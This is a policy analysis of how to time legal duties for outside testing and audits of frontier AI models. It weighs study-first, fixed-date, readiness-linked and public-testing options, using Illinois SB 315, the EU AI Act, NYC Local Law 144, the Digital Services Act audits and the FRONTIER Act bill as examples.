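Liability and independence rules for evaluators only matter once developers are required to hire them. If a legislature imposes that duty too early, there may be no evaluators for developers to hire. If it waits until the profession is mature, several generations of models may reach the public without an outside check.

Suppose a law requires outside testing of every leading model. In a fast case, it takes 18 months from the law's passage until there are enough qualified evaluators for all the covered developers, and in a slow case it takes 42.

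| Option | Fast case (ready in month 18) | Slow case (ready in month 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Study first: 12 months of study, nine of legislation, 12 of notice | Duty starts in month 33 | The study finds too few evaluators, and the legislature has to start again |
| Fixed date in month 24 | Duty starts in month 24 | Duty starts 18 months before every developer can comply |
| Start tied to readiness, with six months' notice | Duty starts in month 24 | Duty starts in month 48 |
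| Duty from month 6, with an exception for failed searches | Some testing from month 6, full testing from month 18 | Some testing from month 6, full testing from month 42 |
| A public body tests from month 12 until private evaluators are ready | Limited public testing for 6 months | Limited public testing for 30 months |

The table is based on a fixed supply of evaluators, but the law itself may change that supply. The dispute in Illinois over the first two options is largely about this effect.

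### A study first, or a fixed date

In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice proposed making audits mandatory only after a study, and only once the necessary auditors and standards existed. It accepted that qualified firms could eventually emerge, but objected that the bill had no process or timetable for creating them.

A study costs little, and it could stop a state from penalising companies for missing requirements they cannot meet. But a firm has little reason to build an auditing team before anyone has to hire one, so a study done before audits are required will tend to find too few auditors. NetChoice also did not explain who would decide whether the preparations were good enough, so opponents could ask for another study.

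NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that the 2028 start leaves enough time to develop auditing methods, and that the law itself will encourage people to develop them. The audit duty begins almost 18 months after the governor signed the act. NYU Stern also considers the audit relatively modest, and suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

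This reply is fairly convincing for compliance audits, which need only a few teams and can draw on existing accounting methods. It would be less convincing for a duty to test models, because investors can fund a new testing company within months, but its staff can gain experience with unreleased models only if developers give them access.

A legislature could also combine the two proposals by commissioning the study and fixing the start date in the same law. The duty would then begin on that date unless legislators voted to postpone it. An unfavourable study would have no effect unless a majority voted to act on it, whereas under NetChoice's proposal, legislators could prevent audits by doing nothing.

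### Waiting for the standards

Lawmakers can also postpone a fixed date when standards are late, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write supporting standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

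In November 2025, less than nine months before the first start date, the Commission proposed that the rules for recruitment and similar uses apply six months after it confirmed that adequate standards or other support were available. The rules for products would apply 12 months after that confirmation. If the Commission never confirmed this, the two sets of rules would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

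In the July 2026 regulation mentioned earlier, commonly called the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council rejected the link and made the two backstop dates fixed. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, since a company cannot schedule a product around a Commission decision that might come in March or November. Even so, companies spent about eight months not knowing whether the August 2026 date would be postponed. The postponement favoured those that had put off preparing, and it may lead others to expect another one.

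The delay was a political choice, because companies could have complied without a harmonised standard, though at greater cost, especially for small companies without specialist lawyers.

For general-purpose models, EU legislators instead kept the start date and delayed enforcement. The Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office had no enforcement powers for the first year, which gave providers time to discuss the new rules with the office while already bound by them, but also meant it could not penalise a provider that ignored its duties. This approach suits a small number of wealthy companies better than the thousands of employers that use recruitment software.

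Tying a duty to readiness also gives power to whoever decides that the preparations are complete. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, the US Congress let a federal agency set the start of the reporting duties in a final rule. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A standards committee with many company employees could cause a similar delay without anyone intending it. A backstop date like the one the Commission proposed limits the delay, but the duty may then begin without standards.

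### When a search for an evaluator fails

The Code of Practice's duty to use external evaluators applies immediately, but Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter excuses a signatory that fails to appoint qualified ones "despite early search efforts". The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such efforts, and the signatory must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies.

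A signatory that uses the exception still has to run its own evaluations and allow for the extra uncertainty. It also has to justify in its report to the AI Office why no external evaluator took part. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the office for help.

The main advantage is that developers use from the beginning whatever testing capacity exists. A laboratory that can test two models a year can start without waiting until the field can test all of them. Failed searches also provide better evidence of a shortage than a general study. If most failed searches concerned manipulation and hardly any concerned hacking, the AI Office would know where to spend its money.

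However, a provider that doesn't want an outside evaluator can arrange for its search to fail. It might offer a low fee, five days with the model and a contract that forbids publication, then report that no qualified laboratory applied. It is also the first to judge who is qualified. The word "early" provides some protection. A 20-day call followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, even if the provider chooses an evaluator the day the call closes. A provider that starts searching two weeks before release has not left enough time.

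The AI Office could check a provider's claim that it found no suitable evaluator by asking for the text of the call, the terms offered and the reasons for rejecting each candidate. A drafter could go further and require the provider to publish the call and offer at least the working conditions that the Code describes. The regulator could also keep the right to name an evaluator when a search fails, though this would work only if one were available.

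No provider appears to have said publicly that it used this exception. The reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any provider has used it.

### Testing by a public body

Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The proposal included yearly outside audits, evaluations by the federal testing centre CAISI before release, and an end to overlapping state laws. Khan argues that the duties OpenAI listed would have to be introduced in sequence. The audits depend on qualified assessors, who depend on a certification scheme and common standards that nobody has built. Evaluations of severe risks depend on methods that CAISI would still have to develop. Requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports could start soonest, because existing ones provide templates.

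The argument is weaker against a compliance audit like the one in Illinois than against a requirement that an outsider certify a model's risks as acceptable, because a compliance audit needs no agreed safety test.

Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. The federal programme for approving cloud services relies on private assessors because there are too many services for officials to examine, but that reason hardly applies to AI, which has only about five leading developers. Government assessors would also not risk losing fees from the developers they assess, and could work more closely with the agencies that hold classified information about weapons.

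A public body can run short of people too. According to Khan, an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. With that budget, CAISI would be limited less by money than by a shortage of secure computers for classified work and of expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more. Many of the best candidates would come from the companies they had to assess, so CAISI would need rules on conflicts of interest.

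The law also has to settle what happens when the agency misses a deadline. Suppose five developers each release two major models a year, and CAISI has one team for each of four risks. If every team needs six weeks per model, CAISI can finish about eight of the ten evaluations. OpenAI's proposal would let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time, so two models a year could reach the public without a completed evaluation. Khan prefers a time-limited extension. That would help when several releases coincide, but if the agency is short of staff all year, each extension delays the next evaluation and the backlog keeps growing.

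### Two earlier audit mandates

New York City's Local Law 144 is a reason not to expect much from an audit mandate alone. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor mainly compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

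The city council passed the law in November 2021. The city postponed enforcement twice and began enforcing the law in July 2023, about 20 months after the vote. That is slightly longer than the notice Illinois has given.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody knows how many of these employers the law covered, so the share with an audit report, below 5%, can't be read as a compliance rate. The law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool.

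The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

More notice would probably not have prevented this, because the calculations are simple and a shortage of auditors was not the main problem. The frontier laws apply to a handful of well-known companies, which avoids much of the confusion about coverage and would make a missing audit report easy to notice. But Illinois could repeat the city's weak enforcement if officials wait for complaints and do not read the reports themselves.

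The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are a closer comparison. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The first group had 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Their duties began in late August 2023, but the Commission's detailed rules for auditors took effect only in February 2024, about halfway through the first audit year.

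The platforms found auditors anyway, and published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits, but smaller specialists did some, including Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. This supports NYU Stern's claim that a mandate can prompt auditors to come forward.

The first reports were less encouraging about standards. The act requires platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections, but there was no accepted measure of how much reduction was enough. Auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had supplied, and some declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors still gave several platforms a negative overall opinion, which requires a negative finding on only one duty.

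Like frontier developers, these platforms are few and mostly rich, and they choose and pay their own auditors. Their experience is therefore good evidence that compliance audits can begin before the methods are mature. It also shows the risk of judging adequacy without an agreed standard. It is weak evidence about model testing, because the platforms' auditors did not have to find out whether an unreleased system had a hidden dangerous ability.

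### The deadlines in the FRONTIER Act bill

The FRONTIER Act bill combines fixed dates for some duties with a start tied to readiness for others. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the schedule is as follows:

| Time | What would happen |
|---|---|
| On enactment | States could no longer impose new duties in the areas covered; developers would have to publish a report with each new frontier model |
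| After 180 days | Rules due on the minimum content of frameworks and on licensing IVOs; federal system for reporting incidents due |
| After one year | Large developers would need a published framework and a compliance auditor |
| One year after the first licence to an IVO with capacity | Very large developers would need an IVO |

If the first suitable IVO received its licence three months after the rules appeared, the last duty would begin about 21 months after enactment. Developers that entered either tier later would have to comply by the date in the table or within 90 days of entering, whichever was later.

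Developers must hire a compliance auditor even if the rules on frameworks have not been published. If the new Under Secretary published those rules three months late, large developers would have about three months to adapt before their own deadline. If the rules took more than a year, developers would have to publish frameworks and hire auditors without knowing the minimum requirements. Both duties also begin on the same day, so the first auditor might have few records to check. Requiring the framework a year before the first audit would solve this.

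The trigger for IVOs has a different weakness, because a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year deadline for every very large developer. If four developers were in that tier and no other IVO qualified within the year, three would be in breach and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, since the bill has no exception for developers that cannot find an available IVO. A better trigger would be enough licensed capacity for the whole tier, with a backstop date after which the Commerce Department would do any missing assessments itself.

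The bill also includes a readiness study, but the study would not delay the bill's schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out. The first report, due a year after enactment, may come too early to show much, but later reports could help Congress decide whether to change the schedule.

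Khan warned that OpenAI's proposal would leave neither state nor federal rules in force if Congress displaced state laws before the federal system worked. Under the bill as introduced, California could lose its incident reporting rules on enactment, 180 days before the federal reporting system is due. The gap for frameworks could last a year. Because the bill bars "new substantive obligations", courts might disagree about whether it displaces laws already in force, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan has named existing laws as targets. Congress could avoid these gaps by keeping each state duty in force until the corresponding federal duty begins.

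These dates may never take effect. As of 9 September 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives had recorded no action on the bill since referring it to two committees on 23 July. Later in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said that a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). There is no sign that the hearing took place. As of early December, the bill had not passed the House, and Trahan's revised text was still unpublished.

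Outside assessment has more support than this record suggests. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Capitol Releases, sees federal third-party evaluation as a very good way to build capacity. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

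Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but the president is a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts pressure for frontier safety legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's planned rewrite would preserve stricter state laws, which could close much of the gap in state protection. The effect will depend on the wording, because a state law might not count as stricter than a federal duty that has been enacted but does not yet apply.

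The rewrite may also create a timing problem. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure such self-improvement. Developers could start disclosing how much of their research is done by AI systems, and auditors could check those figures against internal records. But a duty to certify that the process remains under control would have to wait for a method, or begin with an exception for assessors who cannot reach a conclusion.
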